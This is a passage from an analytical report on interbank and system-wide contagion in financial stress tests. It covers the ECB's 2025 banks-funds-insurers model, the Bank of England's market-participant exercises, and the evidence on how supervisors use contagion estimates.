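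In the 2021 version, a fund that receives a repayment request in step 3 has to find the money in the next round, which is how one sale leads to another. The run stops when a round adds almost no new losses. Sydow and colleagues' runs usually took about ten rounds and never more than thirteen.

For step 4, their version gives each type of security its own price formula:

new price = old price × [1 − *B* × (1 − e<sup>−*λS*/*B*</sup>)]

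*S* is the amount sold, *λ* measures how sensitive the price is to sales, and *B* is the largest fall the formula allows. If *B* is 40%, a sale for which *λS* is 0.05 lowers the price by 4.7%, and a sale four times as large lowers it by 15.7%. RAMSI's prototype used one such curve for all trading assets, and its sensitivity was largely guessed. The ECB researchers estimated theirs from daily prices and trading volumes.

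### Twelve per cent of a first-quarter loss

Grassi and colleagues report that contagion increased first-round losses by 12%. The 12% is relative to a fall of 239 basis points (about 2.4 percentage points) in the first quarter of the scenario.

The official test gives a larger fall. Finadium's *ECB stress test shows banks face €628bn losses from severe shock* reports that the CET1 ratio of the 96 banks the ECB tested would fall by 4 percentage points, to 12.0%. That figure covers three years of losses and income, while ISA covers three months that include the whole market crash. ISA's smaller figure is not simply the first part of the official one, because only the official method lets banks' trading income recover after the initial shock.

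In *Beyond the single bank*, an overview of the ECB's additions to the 2025 test, Rodriguez d'Acri and Shaw (2025) therefore warn against comparing the two totals, but they allow adding the 29 basis points to the official result. This makes the fall about 4.3 percentage points, and contagion adds roughly 7% instead of 12%. The sum still leaves out any contagion in the other eleven quarters, when banks would take most of their loan losses.

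The ECB's 2019 estimate of contagion was much larger, but banks in that test defaulted as soon as they missed their full capital target. With a default threshold of 4.5%, few banks fail, if any, when the banking system's capital ratio starts at about 16% and falls by 2.4 points.

### Who lost most

Banks' second-round losses came from falling securities prices and from the fund shares they owned. Grassi and colleagues do not say how much of the 29 basis points came from each. Investment funds did most of the selling, especially equity funds, which faced most of the withdrawals and had to sell shares as prices fell. Funds also lost the most in both rounds, relative to the value of their portfolios. Their losses spread mainly to insurers, which own a large part of the funds.

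The slides in *2025 MaSTER Macroprudential Stress Test Extension Report* (Assenmacher, Couaillier and Shaw, 2026) give the losses by type of bank. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Type of bank | First round, basis points | Second round, basis points | Second round as % of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All banks | 239 | 29 | 12 |
| Banks important to the global financial system | 273 | 31 | 11 |
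| Universal banks | 228 | 29 | 13 |
| Investment banks | 228 | 5 | 2 |
| Custodians and asset managers | 202 | 14 | 7 |
| Other banks | 200 | 28 | 14 |

The largest banks lost the most in both rounds. Custodians and asset managers lost the least in total because they mostly look after assets that belong to their clients. Investment banks' second-round losses were surprisingly low, given how heavily these banks depend on markets. A likely reason is that they were among the banks with the best hedges, which are positions that gain when their other holdings lose.

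The 2024 paper shows that an average for banks can leave out most second-round losses. It reports the results of running ISA on a fairly mild climate scenario, with an extra shock in which policyholders cashed in 5% of their withdrawable insurance savings. Second-round losses made up 60% of all losses in the system, and funds bore about four fifths of them. For banks alone, they added only about 16% to the first-round loss, close to the 12% in 2025. Failures caused less than 1% of the second-round losses and falling prices caused nearly all the rest, so ISA mostly measures the damage from common exposures. Two decades earlier, Elsinger and colleagues had ranked such exposures ahead of contagion between Austrian banks.

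### What the figure depends on

A fund that pays departing investors from its cash harms no one else. In the 2021 version, however, funds try to keep cash at a constant share of their portfolios. If a fund has assets of 100, including 5 in cash, and investors withdraw 4, it uses only 0.2 of its cash and sells securities worth 3.8, although its cash could have covered the whole withdrawal. Sydow and colleagues note that some funds did this in March 2020. Grassi and colleagues also assume that funds use little of their cash, but concede that they might use more in a real crisis.

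The funds in the 2021 version also sell a share of each asset they own. If they sold their most liquid assets first, prices would fall less, and Sydow and colleagues write that losses might spread considerably less between sectors. They cite evidence that selling a share of each asset describes average behaviour well.

Investors' behaviour is harder to get right. The 2021 paper compared its predicted withdrawals for the first quarter of 2020, when the pandemic hit the markets, with what actually happened:

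| Type of fund | Predicted net outflow | Observed net outflow |
|---|---|---|
| Equity funds | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Bond funds | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| Mixed funds | 1.1% | 3.7% |

The model predicted larger withdrawals from equity funds than from bond funds, when investors were mainly leaving bond funds. The ECB has since changed the sensitivities, so the 2025 run may not contain the same errors. Still, the finding that equity funds face most of the withdrawals comes from this part of the model, and it would be more convincing if the new version were also compared with actual withdrawals.

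Price impact matters at least as much. Fukker, Kaijser and colleagues developed the price-impact method that ISA uses in *Price at risk*. When they gave all securities the same price sensitivity, as many models do, estimated losses doubled on average. When they replaced the average price reaction with the kind seen on very bad days, system-wide losses could triple. The 2024 version of ISA used a bad-day setting, the worst 5% of price reactions. The 2025 article refers to the same method but does not specify the setting, so the 29 basis points are hard to interpret.

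Banque de France and Bank of England's *System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report to the G7, raises a more basic problem with models of this kind. Their price formulas do not specify who buys what the funds sell, and assume a large pool of outside buyers with plenty of money. This assumption is reasonable in a model of banks alone, but less so when the model also includes funds and insurers, which would normally be among the buyers, as sellers. The formulas also fit only sales that are small compared with the market. For larger sales, they may overstate the fall in prices or stop responding to the amount sold. Using average behaviour for everyone can instead make a crisis look milder, because it hides the overreactions that make real crises worse. The report recommends combining such models with exercises in which firms say how they would react.

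Grassi and colleagues give only one sensitivity figure for banks' capital, and it concerns hedging. They set each bank's hedge ratio, the share of its market risk that it has hedged, so that ISA reproduces the market losses in the official test. Banks reported hedging about 20% of their market risk on average, but about a third had negative ratios, meaning that their supposed hedges would add to their losses. If the ratio were 10 percentage points lower, the average CET1 ratio would fall by a further 40 basis points. At that rate, an error of about seven points in the hedge ratio would change the average CET1 ratio by as much as all the contagion in the model does. Such an error is quite possible, since traders can change their hedges within days.

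The article contains no comparable runs for price impact or withdrawals. The nearest substitute is the 2021 paper, which used a two-quarter pandemic scenario and found that adding investment funds to the model lowered banks' capital by about one percentage point. That is more than three times the entire second-round loss of 29 basis points in the 2025 test. The scenario, data and settings all differed, so the gap doesn't measure error, but it is a reason not to treat the 2025 figure as a stable property of the European financial system.

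Insurers can also change the results abruptly. In the 2024 paper, their ability to pass losses on to policyholders reduced total losses by about 8% in the basic scenario. When the market shock was seven to ten times as large, this ability kept at least one insurer from failing and having to sell all its assets, and reduced second-round losses by up to 43%.

### Clearing houses and linked failures

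ISA's network leaves out central counterparties (CCPs), or clearing houses. A CCP stands between the two sides of a trade and pays one if the other fails. Euro area banks put 79% of their derivatives and securities financing, by face value, through CCPs. If a failed member's own collateral does not cover its losses, the CCP uses some of its own money and then a default fund that its members paid into. In 2018 the failure of one small member, the trader Einar Aas, used up two thirds of the default fund at Nasdaq Clearing.

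Antoine Baena and Philippe Molitor estimate this loss in a box in Grassi and colleagues' article. They took the default-fund losses from a stress test of CCPs by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and tripled them, because the banks' scenario was harsher than ESMA's. The result was a loss of €13.7 billion. The CCPs' own money covered €0.5 billion, and their members bore the rest. This lowered the CET1 ratios of the banks in the test by 9.7 basis points on average, and all of them stayed solvent. The fall was larger for some banks, up to about 75 basis points according to Assenmacher and colleagues, because a few large banks do most of the clearing.

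The factor of three looks low. Share prices fall 3.5 times as far in the banks' scenario as in ESMA's, and the other two market shocks that Baena and Molitor compare are 3.3 and 4 times as large. Collateral also absorbs a fixed amount before the default fund loses anything, so a shock three times as large can make the fund lose much more than three times as much. Baena and Molitor defend their choice with a separate ESMA test of more extreme shocks, but acknowledge that their estimate omits the sudden demands for cash that CCPs make in a crisis.

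In a second box, Baena and Alberto Grassi examine what banks lose when several of their counterparties fail together. The official test treats these failures as independent. Fifteen large banks had reported their ten biggest counterparties in each of ten sectors. This gave 634 institutions, some of which did business with as many as 11 of the banks. Baena and Grassi ran 100,000 simulations of how the value of each counterparty's assets might change over a year, keeping the historical correlations between counterparties. A counterparty failed when its assets fell below a threshold based on the probability of default the banks had reported for it.

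Correlating the failures hardly changed the average loss, but it nearly doubled the loss that was exceeded in only 5% of simulations. That loss rose to almost four times the uncorrelated figure when Baena and Grassi used correlations from 2020 and also raised the default probabilities, so correlation alone does not explain all of the increase. In the worst 1% of those stressed simulations, more than a quarter of the banks lost over two percentage points of their CET1 ratio, far more than the average second-round loss in ISA.

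Investment funds accounted for 37% of losses in the middle range of simulations and 72% in the worst tenth. Baena and Grassi describe some linked failures as cascades, but their method can't show that one failure caused another. Two funds that own the same shares would fail together in these simulations even if neither owed the other anything.

### Capital buffers

Rodriguez d'Acri and Shaw compare contagion with the other risks that the ECB added to the 2025 test. The cost to companies of cutting their carbon emissions would lower banks' CET1 ratios by about 74 basis points, and floods would raise banks' loan losses by 77 basis points. Both effects are more than twice as large as the second-round losses in ISA. Some of the other changes reduced losses. In *Simulating dynamic balance sheet reactions and macroprudential policy*, Couaillier, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) let banks shrink their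 balance sheets, which protected their capital ratios but deepened the recession. With all the changes combined, banks lost slightly more capital than in the official 2025 result but less than in the 2023 test.

From this, Rodriguez d'Acri and Shaw conclude that the results support the authorities' "cautious approach" to capital buffers. They do not say how large any buffer should be, and almost any positive figure for contagion would have supported the same conclusion. According to the EBA, supervisors do use the official test in their decisions about individual banks, but neither the overview nor the article on ISA reports that they used the 29 basis points to set any bank's capital requirement.

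According to Rodriguez d'Acri and Shaw, the second-round losses in ISA broadly confirm which banks the official test found vulnerable, whereas the climate losses fall largely on different banks. However, total losses hit larger banks hardest in ISA and smaller banks hardest in the official test. This is partly because larger banks do more business with funds and other non-banks, but ISA also covers a much shorter period.

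Grassi and colleagues draw their clearest policy lesson for funds, which have no buffers comparable to those banks must hold. They suggest that similar protection would reduce forced sales, but they did not run the model with it. They also left out tools that funds already have, such as charging investors a fee to leave or suspending withdrawals.

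## The Bank of England's exercise with market participants

Models such as RAMSI and ISA need a rule for everything their banks and funds might do, and the rules can be wrong, as they were for fund withdrawals in an early version of ISA. In 2023 the Bank of England instead asked real firms what they would do in a crisis, told them what their combined answers implied, and asked them again.

The Bank called its exercise the system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES). *The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario exercise final report* (Bank of England, 2024) describes it as the first of its kind in the world. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. Together they accounted for over 60% of trading in gilts (UK government bonds). The Bank set no pass mark and published no results for individual firms, because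 it wanted to learn about the system as a whole.

The exercise also covered more than 90% of the market for leveraged liability-driven investment (LDI). LDI funds let pension schemes use borrowed money to hold more gilts, as protection against changes in interest rates. When gilt prices fell sharply in autumn 2022, some of these funds had to sell gilts to meet demands for cash. Their sales lowered prices further, which led to more demands for cash, until the Bank intervened.

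### Two weeks of falling prices

In the scenario, a geopolitical crisis breaks out and gilt yields rise by 1.15 percentage points in ten business days, slightly less than in 2022. (When a bond's yield rises, its price falls.) The credit spread on sterling corporate bonds, the extra yield investors demand for lending to companies, rises by 1.3 percentage points, about as much as at the start of the pandemic in 2020. Each move had happened before, but not both at once. A mid-sized hedge fund also defaults, and sovereign wealth funds announce that they will hold less government debt.

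Each firm started from its real positions on 31 October 2023. The scenario covered two weeks, which is too short for a recession to produce bad loans, so the exercise hardly tested banks' capital. Its main results are the amounts of cash needed, bonds sold and loans refused, whereas a contagion module would estimate losses and capital ratios.

### Two rounds of questions

In the first round, non-banks calculated how the scenario would affect their business day by day, and explained what they would do and why. Banks reported how much they would lend to these clients and how many bonds they would buy from them. Bank of England staff checked the answers, corrected discrepancies and scaled up the totals to cover firms that had not taken part.

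They then added up the orders to buy and sell in each market. Where sell orders exceeded buy orders, prices would have to fall further than the scenario had assumed. For the second round, staff therefore increased the shock to credit spreads and made borrowing and hedging harder. They met the firms, pointed out where one firm's plans conflicted with another's, and asked whether they would now act differently. (These are rounds of questions, and have nothing to do with the first-round and second-round losses of a stress test.)

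The final report gives no formula for turning unfilled sell orders into a new price. The Bank also stopped after two rounds, although some orders were still unfilled. The exercise can therefore show which market would come under pressure, but not how far prices would fall.

### A rush for cash

Most of the non-banks' need for cash came from margin calls. A firm that loses money on a derivative has to hand over cash or securities to cover the loss (variation margin). It may also have to increase its deposit against possible future losses (initial margin). The Bank's estimates for the whole market were:

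| Immediate needs | £ billion | How non-banks met them | £ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation margin | 86 | Pledging securities | 80 |
| Initial margin | 8 | Withdrawing from money market funds | 9 |
| Withdrawals by investors | 7 | Borrowing against securities | 6 |
| | | Using cash | 3 |
| | | Other actions | 3 |

Pension schemes and LDI funds faced £81 billion of the margin calls. They could meet most of these by pledging gilts, because regulators had made LDI funds hold larger buffers after 2022. Insurers had renegotiated many of their contracts to let them pledge corporate bonds as well, and met about 30% of their calls that way.

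The larger buffers in LDI funds protected the gilt market, but refilling them put pressure on the corporate bond market. Most LDI managers ask pension schemes for more money once a fund can no longer withstand a further rise in yields of three percentage points, and the schemes then have a week or two to pay. In the scenario, these requests came to £16.5 billion. Many schemes had agreed in advance which assets they would sell, often corporate bonds.

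### Gilts and corporate bonds

Non-banks sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, compared with about £38 billion that LDI funds and pension schemes sold in three weeks in 2022. Of the £4.7 billion, banks bought £2.2 billion for their own hedging and trading, and hedge funds bought £0.9 billion. That left about £1.6 billion for banks to buy as market makers, dealers who buy bonds from clients and hold them until another buyer appears.

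Those purchases used up 70% of what the market makers were willing to hold without charging clients more. Another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest. If hedging had become much harder, the same sales would have reached 130% of the limit. The Bank concluded that the gilt market had become more resilient since 2022, but the margin was narrow. The result also depended on the £2.2 billion that banks bought for themselves, which they probably would not have bought with different starting positions.

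The corporate bond market did worse. Pension schemes and LDI funds wanted to sell about £4 billion of sterling corporate bonds, insurers £1.5 billion, and banks and other fund investors about £1 billion each. Market makers were willing to hold about £4 billion in total, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. In the first round, about £3 billion of sell orders went unfilled.

When staff lowered prices for the second round, nearly all the sellers still wanted to sell. Most banks said they would hold at least 20% less than before, though a few large buyers made up most of the difference. Some insurers and pension schemes bought bonds in the second week, but about £2 billion of orders remained unfilled. The Bank called this a "jump to illiquidity", in which sellers overwhelm the market so quickly that it is hard to establish a price.

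Staff found no sign of a spiral like the one in 2022, because the lower prices did not create large new cash needs. Investors said they would eventually buy, but some would need weeks or months to get permission, find funding and study the companies behind the bonds. The Pensions Regulator planned to work with the industry to improve data on which assets pension schemes intend to sell, so that schemes could see when many others had the same plan.

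### Loans that banks would not make

Participants disagreed most sharply about repo, a loan in which the borrower hands over a bond and agrees to buy it back later at a slightly higher price. More than half of the fund managers counted on extra repo to raise cash in an emergency. Based on the banks' answers, over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more.

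The banks renewed almost all existing loans but would have increased lending to fewer than one in five of the participating clients. Many also doubled the haircut, the gap between the value of a bond and the cash they lend against it. They had money to lend, and several were ready to borrow more from the Bank of England, but they feared clients would default. ISA, by contrast, assumes that those with spare cash will lend it.

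The refusals did little damage in this scenario because the extra loans firms wanted were small, and most firms had other sources of cash. With smaller buffers, some firms would have had to sell assets they had not planned to sell.

Firms also misjudged initial margin. The median estimate by members of clearing houses was nine times the clearing houses' own figure. The clearing houses' models already included data from the crises of 2020 and 2022, so a similar shock raised their requirements by less than 5%. Members had assumed a jump like those in the past (in early 2020, initial margin rose by 40% worldwide). Overestimating made them too cautious, but after several calm years they could underestimate margin instead. The Bank used the members' higher estimates in its totals, so the £8 billion in the table is probably too high for this scenario.

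### What the answers add to a model

The Bank questioned both sides of the same loan, so it could find out before a crisis whether a fund was wrong about what its bank would do. This is the clearest advantage of the method, because funds in a fixed-rule model have no expectations and so cannot make such mistakes. Foulger, a Bank of England official, made the broader point in a speech that behaviour which is rational for each firm can create risks in combination (Foulger (2024), in *The SWES*). Tests of a single sector can miss those risks.

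Modellers could include most of the other findings once they knew about them. They could easily program LDI funds to refill their buffers at a certain threshold. But a modeller working from the events of 2022 would have assumed that the funds would sell gilts, and would not have known about the new contracts and sale plans. The interviews also gave reasons why buyers arrive late, which price formulas like ISA's leave out.

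The Bank also learned that many firms measure risk in similar ways. They base their risk limits on recent price swings, so the limits all loosen in calm years and tighten in a crisis. Several hedge funds reported that the turmoil in the scenario would push them over these limits and force them to cut their positions. This is a form of common exposure that comes from a shared method rather than a shared asset.

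Operational problems got less attention. The scenario contained no computer failures, and firms generally did not quantify such risks. Several warned that asset managers had outsourced work to the same providers, which could become overloaded if all their clients traded heavily at once.

A model is much more useful than an exercise with market participants for follow-up questions, such as what would happen with a different shock or a new set of positions. The Bank therefore planned to apply what it had learned from the exercise to its own simulations, which would require fewer resources than another full exercise. Its Financial Policy Committee welcomed the commitment to update the findings periodically, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2024).

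### Seventeen months for ten days

The exercise ran from June 2023 to November 2024. It required work from the Bank's staff, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Pensions Regulator and specialists at about 50 firms. The specialists had to model the scenario, explain their answers and then reconsider them. The final report gives no figure for the cost.

The fairly reassuring finding about gilts was out of date by the time the Bank published it, as the final report largely acknowledges. In October 2023 hedge funds were lending more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed, and they stood to gain from falling gilt prices. A year later they were net borrowers of about £50 billion and would probably have lost money in the same scenario. Bank staff estimated that if banks also cut their repo lending to hedge funds by 10%, the funds might sell up to £5 billion more in gilts. That would more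 than double total sales and exhaust the market makers' capacity.

### Would firms do what they said?

People who fill in a questionnaire are not under the pressure of a crisis, and they may want to impress the authority that reads it. Banks, for example, have a reason to tell the central bank that they would happily use its lending facilities, and the participating banks said that they would borrow £20 billion from them. Large banks were also optimistic in the European Systemic Risk Board's earlier questionnaire, where they expected a profit while the ECB's model projected a heavy loss.

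The Bank's second round made up for one weakness of that questionnaire by telling firms what the others planned, and the absence of a pass mark gave them less reason to flatter themselves. Staff used several other checks:

- They compared both sides' accounts of the same loans and margin payments.
- They built a model from the firms' own data on their exposures, and used it to judge whether the answers were plausible.
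- They asked firms to explain any planned action that differed from what they had done in past crises.
- They spoke to about 20 other firms, including pension consultants and rating agencies.
- They varied the assumptions, for example by asking banks whom they would cut off if they had to reduce repo lending by 15%. (Hedge funds would have lost the most.)

These checks are most convincing where a contract determines what a firm will do. LDI managers instructed to sell particular bonds have little discretion, so their answers are probably reliable. The checks are weaker for banks' willingness to buy bonds from clients, which depends on judgement at the time. The Bank conceded that in a real crisis the people in charge might be more cautious, especially if clients were selling gilts and corporate bonds at the same time.

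If banks acted more cautiously than they said they would, the corporate bond market would be even less liquid, so the finding about that market would still hold. The finding that the gilt market would cope might not, because there was so little spare capacity.

Events in spring 2026 provided a partial comparison. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026), hedge funds sold about twice as many gilts around the outbreak of conflict in the Middle East as insurers and pension funds had sold in 2022 before the Bank intervened. The hedge funds' sales were spread over a month instead of a week, and the market kept working. Insurers, pension funds and asset managers bought many of the gilts, and repo remained available because lenders had plenty of cash.

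In the exercise, by contrast, banks did most of the buying and repo became harder to get. The two outcomes are compatible because the real shock was much milder and slow buyers had time to act. The real episode supports the Bank's emphasis on the speed of sales, but it did not test what banks would do under severe pressure.

### The second exercise

The Bank has since applied the method to private markets, in an exercise that began in December 2025. It covers private equity funds, which buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and private credit funds, which lend to companies directly. On its page about the exercise, the Bank estimates that companies backed by private equity account for up to 15% of British corporate debt and 10% of private-sector jobs. By October 2026, the Bank was also considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's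 *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

Authorities know much less about private markets than about gilts. The Bank does not regulate the funds and cannot make them take part, as PE Insights' *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets with first-ever sector-wide stress test* points out. Even so, 46 firms volunteered, including Apollo, Blackstone and KKR. The participating private-market managers account for about a third of British private equity buyouts and half of private credit to British companies. Weaker funds may have been less willing to volunteer, which would make the results look too good.

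The Bank sent out the scenario in June 2026. It describes a five-year global recession in which the British economy shrinks by 4% and the Bank raises interest rates to 7%, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Bank of England reveals stress test for private markets* (2026). British share prices fall by 35% and credit spreads on loans to heavily indebted companies widen by four percentage points. The scenario also includes several AI-related shocks, according to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行將對私人市場開展壓力測試* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report that cites Bloomberg.

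Participants have to say how they would manage struggling companies, whether investors would keep providing money, and whether banks would keep lending to the funds. They will then see the combined results and can change their answers. Some have needed help, and Lyon (2026), in *Private credit firms draft in City advisers*, reports that the Bank has allowed them to bring in outside advisers.

The Bank originally expected firms to finish their part in 2026, but Milliken and Seers of Reuters reported that the second round would take place in early 2027, followed by a final report. The Bank planned to publish first-round results by the end of 2026.

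Firms' stated intentions will probably be harder to check this time. Pension schemes had written instructions for selling bonds within days, but a fund manager deciding whether to rescue a company in the third year of a recession has far more freedom. Private assets rarely trade, so there are also few market prices to compare with the firms' valuations.

Recent events offer some real behaviour for comparison. The July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes heavy withdrawal requests at several American private credit funds, some of which limited withdrawals. Such limits can encourage investors to ask for their money early, in case they cannot get it later. After several borrowers defaulted, some banks have also begun to examine their lending to private markets more closely, which could make credit scarcer for other companies.

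## What the six cases show about usefulness to supervisors

The Bank of England's exercise on private markets is still running, so the table covers only its first exercise with market participants. "Points" are percentage points of banks' capital ratio.

| Case | Question asked | Links modelled | Data | Behaviour assumed | Contagion loss | Known effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
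| RAMSI, 2011 test | How would five large banks fare in a long recession? | Interbank loans, fire sales, lost funding | Balance sheets and large exposures, with gaps estimated | Banks follow fixed rules; lenders leave at a threshold | None | None |
| Bank of England solvency contagion model | How much do banks' claims on one another lose as the banks weaken? | Direct claims among seven banks | Reported exposures | Creditors only mark down claims | Negligible in 2016; up to the size of the initial shock on 2008 data | None visible |
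| IMF network simulations | Whose failure would harm others most? | Loans, funding, sometimes guarantees | Country totals or supervisors' reports | Borrowers sell assets to replace lost funding | Euro area, 2025: at most 2.5% of other banks' capital, or 4.4% in turmoil | Advice on data, exposures and supervision |
| ECB interbank models, 2013–2019 | How much do defaults between banks add to a recession's losses? | Interbank claims, later also funding | Simulated networks, then reported large exposures | Mostly fixed; in 2019 banks could cut lending | At most about 0.3 points, then 0.75 or 1.75 | Background for setting buffers |
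| ECB test of banks, funds and insurers, 2025 | What do non-banks' reactions add to banks' losses? | Shared securities, fund shares, loans | Reported holdings and loans | Investors leave funds; funds sell | 0.29 points | Cited in support of cautious buffers |
| Bank of England exercise with market participants | Would core markets cope with a sudden shock? | Margin calls, repo, bond sales | Firms' own positions and answers | Firms stated their plans, then reconsidered | No capital figure; £2 billion of corporate bond sales unfilled | Paper on clearing gilt repo |

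The losses in the six cases cannot be ranked by size because the calculations differ. The periods covered range from two weeks to several years. The IMF usually assumes a failure, while in most of the other calculations a failure occurs only if the scenario causes one. The definition of failure also varies, from running out of capital to missing a target that includes every buffer.

In all six cases, the result depends heavily on a behavioural assumption that is hard to check in calm times. No published evidence shows that a contagion estimate changed a particular bank's capital requirement in any of them. But supervisors also use stress tests to rank banks by the harm they could cause, to find gaps in data and to inform a committee's judgement. The evidence that contagion modules help is strongest for finding data gaps and weakest for setting capital.

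### Setting a bank's capital

Stress tests as a whole do affect capital. The Basel Committee, in which banking supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards, surveyed 31 authorities in 2016. It reported in *Supervisory and bank stress testing* (2017) that the Bank of England, the ECB and the US Federal Reserve had all used stress tests to inform or set capital requirements or buffers. Georgia's central bank turns the result directly into an extra capital buffer.

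This process usually excludes contagion. In 2016, supervisors used each euro area bank's result in the EU-wide test to help set non-binding guidance on how much capital the bank should hold, but the ECB estimated contagion in a separate analysis for its financial stability staff. For tests that banks run themselves, 43% of the authorities gave no guidance on modelling feedback effects of any kind.

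Mexico and Korea may be exceptions. The survey lists both among the four countries with rule-based capital add-ons, and both countries' central banks include contagion in their models. However, the survey does not establish that contagion losses are used to set the add-ons, and in both countries an authority other than the central bank supervises the banks.

There are good reasons for the separation. A bank can check a forecast of its loan losses against its own books, but it cannot check a contagion loss that depends on confidential data about its competitors. It is also unclear which bank should hold the extra capital, because if bank C's failure would hurt bank D, the supervisor could strengthen either one. *Stress-testing banks*, a comparison of tests in the euro area, Japan, Switzerland and the United States, argues that protecting single banks and protecting the system may require different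 test designs.

The American tests avoid the problem by leaving out the network. The Federal Reserve requires banks with large trading or custody businesses to assume the sudden default of the counterparty whose failure would cost them most. The loss counts in the bank's test result and so affects its capital buffer. The calculation needs only the bank's own data, so the bank can check it.

However, the calculation stops after one default. In the four-bank example with a loss given default of 62.5%, A's failure brings down B and then C. An American-style test would charge B for A's default, C for B's, and D for C's. C would lose 3.75 of its capital of 5 and appear to survive, because the test never adds C's claim on A to its claim on B. This calculation is cruder than any in the table, but its effect on capital is clearer.

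### Ranking banks by the harm they could cause

In a Basel Committee survey, Brazil's central bank said it uses its stress test results to rank individual banks. Its contagion test starts with the failure of a large company, which brings down others in its supply chain. The companies and their employees default on bank loans, and the weakened banks may then default on one another. The survey does not report how much this test contributes to the ranking.

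India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, publishes simulated contagion losses twice a year in its *Financial Stability Report*. The report shows what the failure of the most contagious banks would cost the others, without naming the banks. Regular figures let outsiders see whether the danger is growing, which a one-off exercise cannot do. But because the banks are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether a large simulated loss led to any action.

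The rankings are only partly reliable, as the shifting positions of Germany, Italy and Spain in the IMF's 2010 simulations showed. In the 2026 lecture *Systemic Risk in Finance*, Hałaj adds that network models can identify well-connected institutions but cannot always show whether the connections are good or bad. Many small links can spread a loss thinly enough to be harmless, or they can spread the harm to more institutions.

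Such rankings can help a supervisor decide which banks to examine first, but they would be a poor basis for setting the size of a capital surcharge.

### Finding gaps in data

The evidence that these models are useful to supervisors is strong, partly because the benefit does not depend on the model being right. Filling in an exposure matrix reveals which exposures are missing or mislabelled, as the assessors in Luxembourg and the ECB's staff found. Much of the IMF's advice after its simulations was therefore to improve data or analysis.

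Economists who doubt the value of network models agree on this benefit. In *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), then at the Bank for International Settlements, credit stress tests with improving data on interbank exposures, property prices and individual loans, data that authorities might otherwise have thrown away or never collected.

Some newer exercises, including the Bank of England's private markets exercise, explicitly aim to collect data. A French exercise that began in October 2025 asked firms for the daily path of their cash and margin payments under stress, which ordinary reports do not show, according to Banque de France and Bank of England staff.

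How much a data gap matters depends on how well authorities can infer what is missing. For the Basel Committee's *Making supervisory stress tests more macroprudential* (2015), researchers took 23 complete financial networks from 12 countries, hid everything except each institution's totals, and tried several methods of reconstructing the rest. The methods could approximate the true networks quite well, but the best method depended on how many links the real network had and how concentrated it was. A supervisor therefore needs some knowledge of the network before choosing how to estimate it.

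Supervisors also need to keep collecting data, as the ageing British dataset behind Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson's work showed. Nearly all the authorities in the 2017 survey said that getting adequate resources was one of their greatest challenges.

### Informing a committee

Stress tests now inform many decisions about the financial system as a whole. The ECB reported in 2025 that 17 national authorities in the European Economic Area use them to help set capital buffers. The Basel Committee's survey gives earlier examples, including a limit on Dutch mortgages relative to house prices and capital surcharges for important Belgian banks. Neither source shows how many of these decisions took account of contagion.

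Central banks use the models. ECB Occasional Paper 348, an overview of the bank's newer stress-test methods, counts 16 new models in regular policy use, five of which replaced parts of STAMP€. This suggests staff find them worth maintaining, but a committee can read a model's results every quarter and still base its decision on something else. The Bank of England, for example, based its 2017 capital buffer decision on first-round losses.

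The exercise with market participants had the best documented influence. The Bank used the exercise's findings on repo to make the case for a discussion paper on the central clearing of gilt repo. Asset managers also explained that investors withdraw money because they need cash, want to rebalance their portfolios or are unhappy with a fund's performance, and the Bank has since added all three reasons to its models. Participating firms revised their assumptions about how their counterparties would behave.

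These are real effects, though a discussion paper is an early step towards a rule. Banque de France and Bank of England staff also advise supervisors against acting directly on firms' answers, since firms may check a voluntary exercise less carefully than a mandatory report. They recommend first comparing worrying answers with verified data.

The six cases provide moderate evidence that interbank contagion models are useful to supervisors. The evidence is stronger for exercises that explain a mechanism, such as banks refusing to provide repo financing, than for models that produce a single small number.

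### Losses that feed on themselves

Many stress tests are chains of modules in which losses flow from one step to the next but not back, a technical weakness that affects both capital and committee decisions. Hałaj lists this among the current gaps in stress testing. He notes that tests usually examine either solvency or liquidity, although a loss of capital makes funding more expensive and a loss of funding forces asset sales that reduce capital.

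Estimates in the Basel Committee's 2015 paper give an idea of what a one-way chain misses. They come from data on large international banks and use an older capital ratio similar to CET1:

- When a bank's capital ratio falls by 1 percentage point, its cost of market funding rises by 1.12 to 1.41 points.
- When its funding cost rises by 1 point, its capital ratio falls by about 0.3 points.

Suppose the scenario reduces the ratio by 1 point. A chain that runs once adds the effect of dearer funding and arrives at a fall of 1.34 to 1.42 points. But the lower ratio raises funding costs again, which lowers the ratio again. If the effects continue until they die out, the total is

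fall in capital ratio = 1 / (1 − 0.3 × effect of capital on funding costs)

which gives 1.5 to 1.7 points. The one-way chain therefore misses between a ninth and a sixth of the total, and a test with no funding effect misses a third or more. The calculation is only a rough illustration, and the researchers themselves wanted to confirm their estimates with more banks, countries and years.

Banks' reactions cause a related problem. As the ECB noted in 2025, one bank's decision to shrink can change other banks' results, so a supervisor cannot just add up what each bank reports. This supports using one top-down model that calculates all banks' results together.

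Supervisors' own models give widely different estimates of how much such effects matter. In an Austrian simulation, a solvency test alone would have missed a third of the total impact. Forced sales accounted for a quarter of the losses, though the researchers were very unsure how far prices would fall. In Norway's model, funding stress and lower asset values reduced the capital ratio by only about one basis point in an average scenario. The two models differ in design and scenario, so the gap is weak evidence of which country's banks were safer.

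Canada's framework separately calculates credit losses, then losses from runs by creditors who expect a bank to fail, and then losses that spread through the interbank network. In the results the Basel Committee published, runs and network effects together contributed more to the probability of loss than credit losses did. This breakdown is more useful than a single total because a bank exposed to runs needs different treatment from one with bad loans. But the framework assumes that a run costs a bank 2.25% of its risk-weighted assets, which the 2015 paper calls "somewhat arbitrary", so the relative contributions are uncertain.

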